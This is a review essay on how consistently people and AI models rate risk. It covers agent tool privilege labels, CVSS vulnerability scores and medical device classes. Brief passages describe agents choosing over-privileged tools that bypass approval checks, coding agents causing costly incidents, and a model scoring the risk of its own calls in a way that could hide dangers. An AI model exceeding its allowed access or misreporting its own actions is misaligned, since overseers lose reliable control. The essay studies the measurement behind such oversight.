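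An exact match of 60% is weak agreement, because level 1 accounts for 62% of the final labels and rating every tool level 1 without reading the descriptions would have done about as well. The final labels would put only eight or nine tools in a typical sample of 150 at level 3 or above. The human rater disagreed by two levels or more on 34 tools, usually giving the higher rating, so a filter built on this person's ratings would probably have held back several times as many tools. With only one human rater, it is unclear whether the models' ratings were too low or this person was unusually cautious.

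### Where "write" becomes "administer"

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark where each task offers the agent three ordinary tools and three that are more powerful than the task requires. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted labels for 3,264 tools in the benchmark, giving each a class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The cost combines the tool's authority and scope with how long its effects last, how sensitive the data are and whether it bypasses approval. One of the researchers audited a sample and used the disagreements to clarify the rubric. An outside rater then scored another 150 tools without seeing the labels.

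The rater's class matched the label for 82% of the tools, with a kappa of 0.70. Of the 27 mismatches, 20 were tools labeled "write" that the rater classed as "administer". This consistency suggests that the rater set the boundary between the two classes differently, which a clearer definition might fix.

It also makes sense that the ratings differed over the line between "write" and "administer". In the benchmark's example, an agent has to change an employee's manager. One tool makes the change through the usual HR system, and another writes directly to the employee database, skipping the checks. Both tools change the same field. To call the second one "administer", a rater has to judge how much power it has, which is already a step towards grading its risk. If a company required approval for every "administer" tool, at least 20 of the 150 tools would need it under one set of ratings but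 not the other.

The privilege costs differed by 1.14 points on average, and 88% were within two points of each other. Those figures are not corrected for chance, and raters could easily agree by chance on this benchmark. In the HR example, the three ordinary tools have privilege costs of 3 or 4, and the three powerful ones have 8 or 9. Two raters who picked from those six costs at random would be within two points half the time. The tools in an ordinary office catalogue would probably be harder to rate, because few are so obviously excessive.

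### Agreement on what a tool does

The best results for tools themselves come from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study of permission rules that required information about what each tool could do. Three people labelled 120 tools from MCP servers. They recorded one or more types of action each tool could take, such as reading, deleting, sending or spending. They also recorded whether it handled sensitive data, such as health or financial records, and whether its effects reached beyond the user's environment to other people, money or the physical world.

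Alpha was 0.88 for action type, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 for data sensitivity and for effects on others. These figures are high for a sample that deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools. One likely reason is that raters labelled the strongest capabilities the tool's definition indicated, so they didn't each have to decide whether to rate a typical call or the worst one.

The raters in Yan's study agreed about which tools handle financial or health data, but they did not have to rate how dangerous the tools were. In Li and colleagues' study, the human and the models differed most on tools that handle such data. People may easily see that a tool reads bank records and still disagree about whether to rate its danger as 2 or 4. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different tools and Yan's tools may have had clearer descriptions.

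Even Yan's raters were agreeing about definitions, since they didn't run the tools or inspect the code.

Ratings based on descriptions don't always agree this closely. Stein recruited 14 people with postgraduate training in machine learning to check Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels. Without seeing Claude's answers, eight classified 100 tools each and the other six classified 100 servers each. Their answers matched Claude's on 72% to 85% of items, depending on the question.

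The kappas vary much more, and appear to measure agreement among the people. Stein says so for task domain and in a figure caption, although some sentences could be read as comparing people with Claude. Kappa was 0.7 for whether a tool perceives, reasons or acts, and 0.5 for its more specific function. For task domain, which is the kind of work a tool supports, people chose from 12 broad categories, and kappa was 0.57 when they classified tools and 0.32 when they classified whole servers. It was only 0.3 for whether a server gives access to a narrow environment, such as one company's software, or a general one, such as the open web.

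Some of the figures may be low because about two-thirds of the servers fall into a single domain, information technology, and this imbalance makes a high kappa harder to reach. But the question about narrow and general environments is also hard in itself, much like MCP's open-world hint. The domain labels also affect risk ratings, because a tool matched to the wrong line of work can get the wrong stakes score.

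### Judging what an agent has already done

In other studies, people judge finished runs, where they can see every call the agent made and what happened next. In *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026), raters flagged obvious misuse of tools, such as calling one that didn't exist, and used four-point scales to score how risky the tool calls were and how helpful the agent had been. Pairs of raters gave the same answer 98.6% of the time for misuse, 91.5% for risk and 49.6% for helpfulness. On this evidence, people agree far more often on how risky an agent's actions were than on how helpful it was.

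Agreement on risk rises only from 91.5% to 91.7% if scores one point apart also count as agreement. So when two raters disagreed about risk, they were nearly always at least two points apart on the 0-to-3 scale. They seem to have used the scale almost as a yes-or-no question, and to have disagreed about whether anything risky had happened at all.

These percentages also aren't corrected for chance agreement. In the study's main test, an automatic judge rated more than 90% of runs safe for 14 of the 17 systems. If 95% of the human scores had been "no risk", two people assigning scores at random in that proportion would have agreed about 90% of the time.

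The same study has an even higher figure, 99.5% agreement among four annotators who judged whether written tasks were safe and matched the intended design. This figure deserves less weight because the annotators could see the name of each task version, and the names included "easy benign" and "covert malicious".

As in *AgentBoundary*, people agreed about harm in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025). An expert panel went through long tasks step by step and marked the harmful tool calls. Fleiss' kappa was 0.82, higher than the 0.75 the panel reached on whether the tasks were plausible. The experts had training and calibration beforehand and spent more than 200 hours on annotation. Most people rating a company's tools would have neither that preparation nor that much time.

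In *EvoRiskBench*, Kuang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people, many with a background in security, to classify 11 short scenarios of attacks on an agent. In six scenarios, participants identified where the attack entered, such as through a file or the agent's memory. In the other five, they identified its direct technical effect, such as leaking or destroying data. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.904 for entry points and 0.723 for effects, even though participants had nine entry points to choose from and only five effects. In the hardest scenario, a quarter of the participants did not choose the most popular answer. Participants did not rate severity, and the benchmark's harm scores, which run from 0 to 10, came from an AI judge.

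*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) has a similar gap. The study collected 547 reports of coding agents causing trouble in everyday use, including one that ran up a $2,400 cloud bill. After practising on 100 reports together, two annotators coded small test sets using the study's taxonomy of failures and reached kappas of 0.93 and 1.00 with the lead author. The study also rated severity on five levels and put 326 incidents in the top two, but its account of the severity scale includes no separate agreement figure.

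### Is danger harder to agree on than function?

*CyberDualEval* (2026) also reports how often raters agreed, although it concerns cyber risk in language models rather than agent tools. Three annotators graded about 430 items in ordered bands. Pairs of annotators chose the same band 52.5% of the time and came within one band 86.8% of the time, with an ordinal alpha of 0.615.

The table lists the figures that correct for chance, from highest to lowest.

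| Study | Question | Type | Raters | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues | Where did the attack enter? | Description | 20 people | 0.90 |
| Yan | Is the data sensitive, and are others affected? | Description | 3 people | 0.89 |
| Yan | What kinds of action can the tool take? | Description | 3 people | 0.88 |
| Li and colleagues | How risky is the tool? (Seal-Tools) | Grade | 3 models | 0.86 |
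| *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* | Is this call harmful? | Yes or no | Expert panel | 0.82 |
| Kuang and colleagues | What was the technical effect? | Description | 20 people | 0.72 |
| Parkinson and colleagues | Read, write or administer? | Mixed | 1 person against AI-drafted labels | 0.70 |
| Stein | Does the tool perceive, reason or act? | Description | 8 people | 0.7 |
| *CyberDualEval* | Which risk band? | Grade | 3 people | 0.62 |
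| Stein | What kind of work does the tool support? | Description | 8 people | 0.57 |
| Li and colleagues | How risky is the tool? (UltraTool) | Grade | 3 models | 0.52 |
| Li and colleagues | How risky is the tool? (both) | Grade | 1 person against final labels | 0.36 |
| Stein | What kind of work does the server support? | Description | 6 people | 0.32 |
| Stein | Narrow or general environment? | Description | 6 people | 0.3 |

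Descriptions of what tools do account for both the top three agreement figures and the bottom two, so it is too simple to say that people agree on what tools do and disagree on how dangerous they are. There is some evidence that people disagree when they grade danger on several levels, where their agreement was only 0.62 or 0.36. The only high figure for grading on several levels comes from models.

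Whether the rater can see the answer seems to matter more. A tool's definition usually shows whether it sends email, and a recorded run shows whether an agent leaked a password, even though the second question is about harm. Raters have to supply for themselves which systems a server can reach in a particular company and how much damage a mistake would do there, because the definition doesn't include those details. This would explain why the yes-or-no harm judgments come near the top of the table and the question about narrow and general environments comes last. But the idea comes from the same few results it explains, and nobody has tested it directly.

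Comparing studies can't settle the matter, because they differ in too many ways. They use different tools, different numbers of rating levels and different statistics (plain kappa, weighted kappa or alpha), and in some samples nearly everything is harmless. The figures are also uncertain. By Bland's approximate formula, the 95% confidence interval for Parkinson and colleagues' kappa of 0.70 runs from about 0.60 to 0.80. The real range is probably wider, because the 150 tools came in 25 groups of six similar ones. No interval can show whether a different outside rater would have been more lenient.

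A fairer test would have the same people describe and grade the same items. Two of these studies come close. Parkinson and colleagues' outside rater chose both a class and a cost for every tool, but agreement on class was measured by kappa and agreement on cost by the average gap in points, so the two can't be compared. Yang and colleagues' raters agreed more often on misuse than on risk, which fits the pattern, but the misuse question had two possible answers and the risk question had four. They also agreed least about helpfulness, which has nothing to do with danger. Perhaps people find it harder to place things on a scale than to answer yes or no.

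The missing experiment would be easy to run. Five people could label a few hundred tools by action, data and reach, then grade them for risk, and the researchers could report the full tables of labels and grades. If the raters agreed on the labels but not on the risk grades, the rubric would need clearer rules for turning labels into grades. If they disagreed on the labels, better rules wouldn't help much, and the tools would need better descriptions.

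### Why agreement among models proves little

Several models may agree because they share a mistake. They learn from much of the same text, and in these studies they see the same prompt and short description. Suppose three models each rate one tool in five too low. If their mistakes are independent, all three will underrate a given tool less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If vague descriptions mislead them all in the same way, they will underrate the same fifth of the tools and agree perfectly.

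Li and colleagues' results suggest that models sometimes agree with each other on a rating that differs from a person's. People reviewed only the 777 of 6,108 tools (13%) on which the models' ratings were two or more levels apart. At that rate, about 19 tools in a random sample of 150 would have been reviewed, but an independent human rater differed from the final label by two or more levels on 34. Even if all the reviewed tools were among those 34, the models had agreed to within one level on the other 15 or so. Checking only the tools on which models disagree would miss such cases.

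A model labelling the same tool differently between runs can be a useful warning, though consistent labels don't prove that it is right either. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 label ten clear tools and ten difficult ones, ten times each. The clear tools got the same labels every time, while half of the difficult ones got different action labels between runs. Asking the model how confident it was worked less well, as only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence level set for human review.

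Those errors would have affected what an agent was allowed to do. On 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine the instructions, the model got the main action right for 90%, but the complete set of actions for only 69%. Yan then simulated rules that each banned one type of action. With the model's labels, the rules let through 14% of the tools they should have stopped. Sending the low-confidence cases to a person reduced this to 11%. Most of the mistakes remained because the model had made them confidently.

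Less is known about the risk scores that Anthropic obtained from Claude for nearly a million tool calls. The researchers say they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where possible, but privacy rules prevented them from reading customers' calls. The main report gives no result for risk comparable to the hand check on human involvement, and it leaves the details of validation to an appendix.

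Claude also had to score some calls without knowing whether they were real. Calls that planted hidden code to steal access keys were among the highest-scoring groups, averaging 6.0 out of 10, but Anthropic's researchers believe that many such thefts were security tests, so a harmless exercise could get a high score. Dangerous calls with low scores may be harder to find, because Claude made the calls as well as scoring them. If it deleted a file because it saw no danger, it might well give the deletion a low score for the same reason.

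## How consistent are CVSS scores after two decades of use?

People have rated software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers into programs, for far longer than they have rated agent tools. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, dates from 2005 and comes with detailed rules, worked examples and a free online calculator. Despite this long practice and documentation, CVSS users agree on only some questions. On others, professionals who score flaws every week agree little more often than they would by chance.

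### From eight answers to one score

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security teams, maintains CVSS. It released version 4.0 in November 2023, but *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) describes version 3.1, from 2019, as still the most widely accepted. Under version 3.1, the rater answers eight questions, known as the base metrics, about a flaw. Seven of the answers have numerical weights, and the eighth, Scope, changes the formula.

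| Metric | What the rater decides | Options and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62 (0.68), high 0.27 (0.50) |
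| User Interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | How badly the attack exposes data, alters data or stops the system working (three separate answers) | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The weights in brackets apply when Scope is "changed", which means a flaw in one protected area can harm something outside it. For example, malicious code might escape from a sandbox and reach the rest of the computer.

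NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* lists the formulas:

1. Base impact = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)
2. Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
3. Score if Scope is unchanged = 6.42 × base impact + exploitability
4. Score if Scope is changed = 1.08 × [7.52 × (base impact − 0.029) − 3.25 × (base impact − 0.02)¹⁵ + exploitability]

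A flaw with no impact scores 0. For other flaws, the calculator caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to the next tenth. The severity bands are the same as in AIVSS, with medium starting at 4.0, high at 7.0 and critical at 9.0. FIRST notes in the version 3.1 specification that software makers, analysts and security companies will all score flaws, and says scoring is meant to be "agnostic to the individual and their organization".

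A flaw that Cisco fixed in 2020 shows how much one answer can affect a CVSS score. Someone logged in as an administrator of a web-based Cisco management program could insert database commands into the program's input, a technique called SQL injection, and then read, change or delete data they should not have been able to access. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, scored the flaw with network access, low complexity, high privileges, no user interaction, unchanged Scope and high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The table shows the score for these values and the score when only Scope is changed.

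| Step | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Base impact | 1 − 0.44³ = 0.915 | 0.915 |
| Impact part of the score | 5.87 | 6.05 |
| Exploitability | 1.23 | 2.29 |
| Total | 7.11 | 8.334 × 1.08 = 9.001 |
| Score | 7.2 (high) | 9.1 (critical) |

More than half of the increase comes from the weight for privileges, because needing an administrator's login lowers the score less when the damage can spread. Rating Attack Complexity as high instead, with Scope unchanged, lowers the same flaw's score to 6.6, which is medium.

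The formula can also give a score slightly outside the intended severity band. Its designers sorted combinations of answers into severity groups, then adjusted the formula until each score fell within 0.5 of the right band. According to FIRST, a combination that the experts considered high can score from 6.6 to 9.3.

### Where 196 users disagreed

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) reports the fullest test of agreement, a survey of 196 people who were using CVSS in the winter of 2020–21. About half rated themselves advanced or expert in version 3.1. Each person scored one of two sets of four security problems.

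The researchers looked for common flaws that raters argue about. After consulting three experienced users and surveying 18 more, they concentrated on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope. They chose six vulnerabilities:

- A bug in Google Chrome and another in Adobe Acrobat, both of which an attacker can trigger with a malicious image inside a PDF.
- Android banking apps that don't check whether they are connected to the bank's real server, so an attacker can intercept the connection.
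- The Cisco flaw.
- Two cross-site scripting flaws in an online-course platform, which let an attacker's code run in a visitor's browser. In the "reflected" kind, the visitor has to click a specially made link. In the "stored" kind, the code sits on the site and runs for anyone who opens the page.

The next table uses the raw counts from *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, which the researchers published with the study. "Pairs agreeing" is the chance that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer.

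| Flaw | Metric | Answers | Documented answer | Pairs agreeing | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Attack Vector | Network 70, local 29 | Network | 58% | 0.33 |
| Acrobat | Attack Vector | Local 59, network 39, physical 1 | Local | 51% | 0.21 |
| Banking apps | Attack Vector | Network 66, adjacent 29, local 4 | Network | 53% | 0.75 |
| Reflected scripting | User Interaction | Required 73, none 24 | Required | 62% | 0.25 |
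| Stored scripting | User Interaction | Required 57, none 40 | Required | 51% | 0.02 |
| Reflected scripting | Scope | Unchanged 59, changed 38 | Changed | 52% | 0.04 |
| Stored scripting | Scope | Unchanged 59, changed 38 | Changed | 52% | 0.04 |
| Cisco | Scope | Unchanged 63, changed 34 | Unchanged | 54% | 0.08 |
| Acrobat | Scope | Unchanged 60, changed 39 | Unchanged | 52% | 0.04 |
| Chrome | Scope | Unchanged 62, changed 37 | Unchanged | 53% | 0.05 |

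Finn's coefficient compares the spread of the answers with the spread expected if people picked at random, with every option equally likely. It treats the options as evenly spaced, so two people who choose neighbouring options count as disagreeing only slightly. Pairs of participants agreed less often about the banking apps than about Chrome, but the coefficient is more than twice as high for the apps because "network" and "adjacent" are neighbouring options.

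The Scope results are the worst. About 60% to 65% of participants chose "unchanged" for all five flaws, whether or not that was the documented answer, so their answers barely depended on the flaw. For the three flaws in the first set, Fleiss' kappa works out at about −0.01, which means agreement was no better than chance.

In the Attack Vector dispute, some participants reasoned that a malicious PDF arrives over the internet, and others that the bug is in software on the victim's own computer. Under FIRST's guidance, the Acrobat flaw is local because another program receives the file and passes it on, while the Chrome flaw counts as a network attack. Most people would describe the two bugs in nearly the same words, and their official assessments differ only in Attack Vector, yet a rater who follows the rules scores Acrobat 7.8 and Chrome 8.8.

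These disagreements lead to different severity ratings. For the Cisco flaw, 25 people arrived at medium, 52 at high and 20 at critical. For stored scripting, 49 of 97 arrived at high or critical and 48 at a lower rating, so a company that fast-tracks everything rated high or above would have had about an even chance of fast-tracking the fix. Two randomly chosen participants arrived at the same severity band 36% to 50% of the time, depending on which of the six vulnerabilities they were rating.

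Typical disagreement is probably smaller than this, because the researchers deliberately picked contentious metrics. Participants also worked from short descriptions, whereas raters at work usually know the product and often ask a colleague. But people also disagreed on metrics other than the three chosen. For the Acrobat flaw, 51 people rated Attack Complexity low and 48 rated it high. For the Cisco flaw, more than 90 of 97 people gave high ratings for both confidentiality and integrity, probably because the description said that an attacker could read, change and delete data. Agreement about agent tools was also highest when raters had the answer in front of them.

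The other two problems in the survey were weaknesses that can't be exploited on their own: a web server that reveals its version number, and a router's web interface that omits a protective setting on its cookies. Under FIRST's rules, anything that causes no damage scores 0, but only 16 of the 196 participants got that result, and ratings of the cookie problem ranged from none to critical. One participant admitted to arbitrarily choosing "physical" as the attack vector to get a low score. When raters can see the score change as they answer, some will choose answers that produce the score they want.

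### The same people nine months later

In autumn 2021, 59 of the participants scored two of their original problems again, mixed in with two that were new to them. Of these participants, 68% gave at least one of the original problems a different severity the second time. Across all the repeated ratings, 51 of 118 (43%) changed.

The 68% is almost exactly what we would expect if each rating independently had a 43% chance of changing, so the changes don't seem to come from a few careless people. The group also didn't become stricter or more lenient over time, since 27 ratings went up and 24 went down.

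Comparing these results with the main survey gives a rough idea of how much disagreement comes from firm differences of opinion.

| Problem | Same person gave the same severity twice | Two different people gave the same severity |
|---|---|---|
| Stored scripting | 59% | 36% |
| Acrobat | 56% | 50% |
| Server version | 66% | 51% |
| Cookie setting | 44% | 32% |

Participants matched their own earlier ratings only somewhat more often than they matched other people's. If they had held settled but conflicting views, the figures in the middle column would be close to 100%. The samples are small, with 27 or 32 people per problem, and everyone in the repeat had volunteered. Even so, having one trusted person do all the scoring would probably remove less of the inconsistency than a manager might hope.

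### Does experience help?

Wunder and colleagues also looked at which participants gave the documented answers most often. Neither years of using CVSS nor self-rated knowledge of the documentation made a measurable difference. Participants who consulted the documentation while scoring did better by about 0.4 standard deviations, and those who correctly answered more questions about its rules also did better. Only about a quarter of participants used the official documents when scoring, and around 30% had never read them.

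FIRST tells raters to assume the reasonable worst case when they judge impact. Only 65 of the 196 participants said they did so, while 121 said they pictured a realistic scenario. Raters of agent tools face the same choice between worst-case and realistic scenarios, which FIRST's written rule didn't settle for these participants.

But better reading habits might not solve the problem. All the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in correct answers, and people who look things up may just be more careful in general.

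By contrast, an earlier experiment by Luca Allodi and colleagues (2020) found that accuracy rose with years of work experience, according to Wunder and colleagues' summary. In that experiment, 73 students and security professionals scored 30 flaws. Computer science students did worst, but scores also varied widely among the professionals and the security students.

Both findings could be right, because people may do most of their learning early on. Allodi's group included beginners, while Wunder's consisted entirely of working users with a median of five years' practice. Allodi and colleagues also left out Scope because even the experts who designed CVSS disagreed about it, so long practice seems unlikely to help much with that metric.

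In a larger and older study, also described by Wunder and colleagues, Hannes Holm and Khalid Afridi (2015) collected ratings from 384 people under version 2 of CVSS. The severity ratings they gave differed from those in the NVD in 38% of cases.

Both earlier studies used the NVD's ratings as the standard, but other expert organisations sometimes disagree with the NVD. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for CERT/CC as of 02/09/2023* (2023) compares the NVD's ratings with those of CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities. For one flaw from 2020, the two matched on four of the eight metrics, and one rated the attack as local while the other rated it as a network attack. For another flaw, they matched on seven. Disagreements like these show that a rater who differs from the NVD isn't necessarily wrong, though a few cases aren't enough to estimate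 how often they occur.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST removed Scope in version 4.0. Raters now judge confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems affected. User Interaction now has three options instead of two: none, passive and active. The new specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), lists most stored scripting flaws as passive and reflected ones as active. Raters who read these definitions can now settle one of the disputes in Wunder and colleagues' survey.

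FIRST also split Attack Complexity in two. One metric now covers defences the attacker has to get around, and the other, Attack Requirements, covers circumstances that happen to make the attack possible, such as the attacker being positioned between the victim and the server.

The method of calculating scores is also new. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes how its working group sorted the about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 sets. Experts compared the sets with one another, and the group turned the comparisons into a ranking with Elo, the method that ranks chess players from their game results. Five of the group's more than 30 members then chose the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical, and the group averaged their choices. Many companies attach deadlines to these boundaries, so the five volunteers' opinions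 now strongly influence which flaws get fixed first.

Wunder and colleagues collected their data under version 3.1, so we can't tell from their results whether raters agree more under version 4.0. The new wording may improve agreement somewhat, since it deals directly with two of the metrics that caused trouble. But raters still have to decide where the vulnerable system ends and the next one begins, which was much of the difficulty with Scope. They also have more opportunities to differ, because there are now 11 base metrics instead of eight. Attack Vector keeps the same four options, so raters may well continue to disagree about malicious PDFs.

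### Four scoring systems and 600 Microsoft flaws

Security teams can also choose between scoring systems. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, compared four of them on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024:

- CVSS rates severity.
- The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, uses machine learning to estimate the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.
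- Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), the decision-tree method, ends in one of four actions, from "track" to "act".
- The Exploitability Index predicts exploitation from a flaw's description and the product's history.

The researchers divided each system's scores into bins and measured agreement between pairs of systems. Kappa ranged from −0.01 to 0.03, which means practically no agreement beyond chance. Only five vulnerabilities appeared in the top 100 of all four systems.

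The kappa values overstate how much the systems disagree. If EPSS gave every flaw a probability of one hundredth of its CVSS score, so that a 9.8 became 9.8%, the two systems would rank all flaws in the same order. But all the EPSS values would fall in the lowest of ten equal bins, and kappa would be 0. Using rank correlations, which avoid this problem, Koscinski and colleagues found weak to moderate agreement between CVSS and both EPSS and the Exploitability Index. The short list of shared top priorities is better evidence of real conflict, although ties complicate it too. CVSS gave so many flaws identical scores that its "top 20" contained 198 flaws.

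One defence of these systems is that they were never meant to agree. Koscinski and colleagues make much the same point, noting that CVSS rates how dangerous a flaw is, EPSS estimates whether attackers will soon use it, and SSVC helps decide what to do about it. Attackers may ignore a severe flaw that is awkward to exploit and make heavy use of a moderate one. Hellsten and colleagues summarise an analysis of about 132,000 CVSS scores and 270,000 EPSS records that found no clear correlation between severity and the likelihood of exploitation.

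That reply is partly convincing, and FIRST warns that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. But many users ignore the warning. In Wunder and colleagues' survey, 110 of 196 people said their workplace used CVSS to assess risk, and 108 said it mainly used the base score without adjustment. The reply also doesn't explain the results for Scope, where everyone was answering the same question about the same flaw.

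### Scores against real attacks

Comparing scores with actual attacks tests their validity. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and 13 of the 600 Microsoft flaws were on it. CVSS gave 12 of those 13 a score of 7 or more. But more than half of the 600 flaws scored 7 or more, so a team using that cut-off would have had to fix over 300 flaws to deal with those 12.

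EPSS gave nine of the 13 a probability below 10%, gave one a probability above 70% and had not scored the other three. Koscinski and colleagues then checked all 1,226 flaws on CISA's list at the time. Before being listed, only 19.9% had reached a probability of 50% in any monthly score, and 22.4% had no score. The researchers conclude that EPSS is unreliable as a predictor on its own.

This may be too harsh. When only about 2% of flaws are on the list, a 9% probability is already comparatively high, and even accurate forecasts will give low probabilities to many events that happen. A fairer test would also count the flaws that nobody exploited, and check whether about 9% of all flaws given a 9% probability were exploited. The missing scores are a more serious problem, because without a score a team gets no warning.

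The SSVC results depend almost entirely on how important the affected systems are assumed to be. Koscinski and colleagues didn't know this for any particular organisation, so they scored every flaw three times, assuming low, medium and high importance. The top category contained zero, eight and 13 exploited flaws respectively. SSVC also had an unfair advantage, because the raters used CISA's list to decide whether attackers were already exploiting a flaw.

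### Why people keep using CVSS, and what carries over to agent tools

CVSS users know about these problems. In Wunder and colleagues' survey, 169 of 196 participants agreed that scores depend on who calculates them, and 97 thought there was too much inconsistency. Yet 157 found CVSS helpful for assessing vulnerabilities, and 142 wanted to keep using it, though the survey excluded people who had already stopped using it. Participants valued it for explaining severity to customers in a common language and as a rough guide to what to fix first. One liked CVSS "for the questions it asks" but disliked the scoring.

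As that comment suggests, the CVSS feature most worth copying is FIRST's requirement that anyone who publishes a score also publish the answers behind it. When two teams score the Cisco flaw at 7.2 and 9.1, they can see that they differ only on Scope, and argue about that. If two people rate the office assistant's email tool "medium" and "high" and record only those ratings, they can't tell where they disagree.

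Scope also closely resembles two of the ratings for agent tools, MCP's open-world hint and Stein's question about narrow and general environments. All three depend on where one system stops and another starts, which a short description seldom makes clear. CVSS users struggled with Scope for eight years before FIRST dropped it. Because AIVSS starts from a CVSS score, any disagreement about the underlying flaw carries over into the AIVSS score.

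Other parts of the CVSS experience transfer less well. CVSS rates a defect, and four of its eight base metrics describe what an attacker needs to exploit it. Those metrics would not apply if the office assistant deleted the wrong folder while working as designed, with no attacker involved. The consequences of a wrong rating also differ. Installing a patch ends the danger from an underrated flaw, but an underrated tool has no defect to patch, so the agent can keep using it without approval until someone questions the rating.

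Researchers can also check CVSS scores against a public, though incomplete, record of attacks. The closest equivalent for agents so far is Al Hasan and Biswas's collection of incident reports, which covers only coding agents and only cases in which something went wrong. Researchers therefore can't use it to estimate how often a tool with a given rating runs without causing harm.

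## How reliably are medical devices put into risk classes?

A medical device's risk class has legal force, unlike a CVSS score, which a company can ignore. The class determines how much evidence and outside review the device needs before it can be sold. Regulators class a device by the use its maker declares, so the rater has less to guess than when rating an agent's tool. Even so, when four specialists separately classed the same 69 health apps, their agreement was low (kappa = 0.33).

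### Written rules in Europe, precedents in the US

European Union law puts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from the lowest risk to the highest. The maker states the device's intended purpose, and 22 rules assign a class based on that purpose and on features such as how invasive the device is. According to *Medical Device Apps*, an introduction for developers, the maker of a Class I device can declare for itself that the device complies with the law. From Class IIa upwards, the maker needs a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices against the law. An AI device that needs this outside check usually counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act.

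The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three classes, I to III, and relies much more on precedent than European raters, who mainly apply written rules. A device's class depends largely on whether an equivalent device is already on the market, so American raters look for the device it most resembles. More than 1,700 product codes record the earlier decisions.

In *Measuring Cross-Jurisdictional Transfer of Medical Device Risk Concepts with Explainable AI*, Han and Ceross (2026) tested whether the two systems and China's classify devices by the same logic, as well as using the same terms. They described 141,942 devices by seven features from the EU rules, such as whether a device is implanted, and checked whether these features helped a model predict each device's class. When they extracted the features in the same way for all three jurisdictions, adding them raised the model's F1 score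 (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) by less than 0.01 in each.

That result is weak evidence about the regulators, because the features hardly helped even with EU devices, whose classes are supposed to follow from them. The problem may be the records, which average 36 characters in the EU database. People who tried to label the features by hand couldn't determine 52% of them. Even a sound class may be impossible to reconstruct from a short description, which is often all that a rater of agent tools has.

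### Rule 11, step by step

Software has its own EU rule, Rule 11. Before applying it, the rater has to decide whether the software is a medical device at all, which depends on whether the maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. If so, the rater works through these steps:

1. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is Class IIa.
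2. If those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, or surgery, it is Class IIb. If they may cause death or irreversible deterioration, it is Class III.
3. Software that monitors processes in the body is Class IIa, or Class IIb if it monitors vital signs and a change could mean immediate danger.
4. All other software is Class I.

If several of these apply, the strictest one decides the class.

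The second step takes the most judgment. Under Rule 11, the class depends on what a decision "may cause", with no minimum probability, so a rater has to decide which unlikely harms to count. An app that wrongly attributes a headache to stress will usually do no harm, but it could delay treatment for a stroke. CVSS users disagreed over the same choice between the typical case and the worst one.

Rule 11 draws on a grid for "software as a medical device" (SaMD) from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The grid crosses the patient's condition with the significance of the software's information, and its categories run from I, the lowest, to IV. *Impact of the Regulatory Framework on Medical Device Software Manufacturers* reproduces it:

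| What the software does | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs clinical management | I | I | II |
| Drives clinical management | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

Roughly, software "drives" management if it steers what a clinician does next, and "informs" it if it offers one input among several. Small differences of opinion matter because 10 of the 12 possible one-step moves across or down the grid change the category.

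Each jurisdiction has adapted the categories, which are not legal classes, in its own way. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019), which representatives of all the EU countries endorsed, matches the grid to EU classes. It puts none of the nine cells in Class I, so even software that only informs the treatment of a minor complaint, which is in the grid's lowest category, needs a notified body in Europe.

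### One "AI doctor" in two systems

*The regulatory status of health apps that employ gamification* (Freyer, Wrona and colleagues, 2024) describes an app that a rater could struggle to classify. It has a step counter, a blood pressure log and a chatbot based on GPT-4 and branded as an "AI doctor". Users pay for messages with an in-app currency, which they earn by logging in daily and watching advertisements. In testing, the chatbot gave incorrect medical information.

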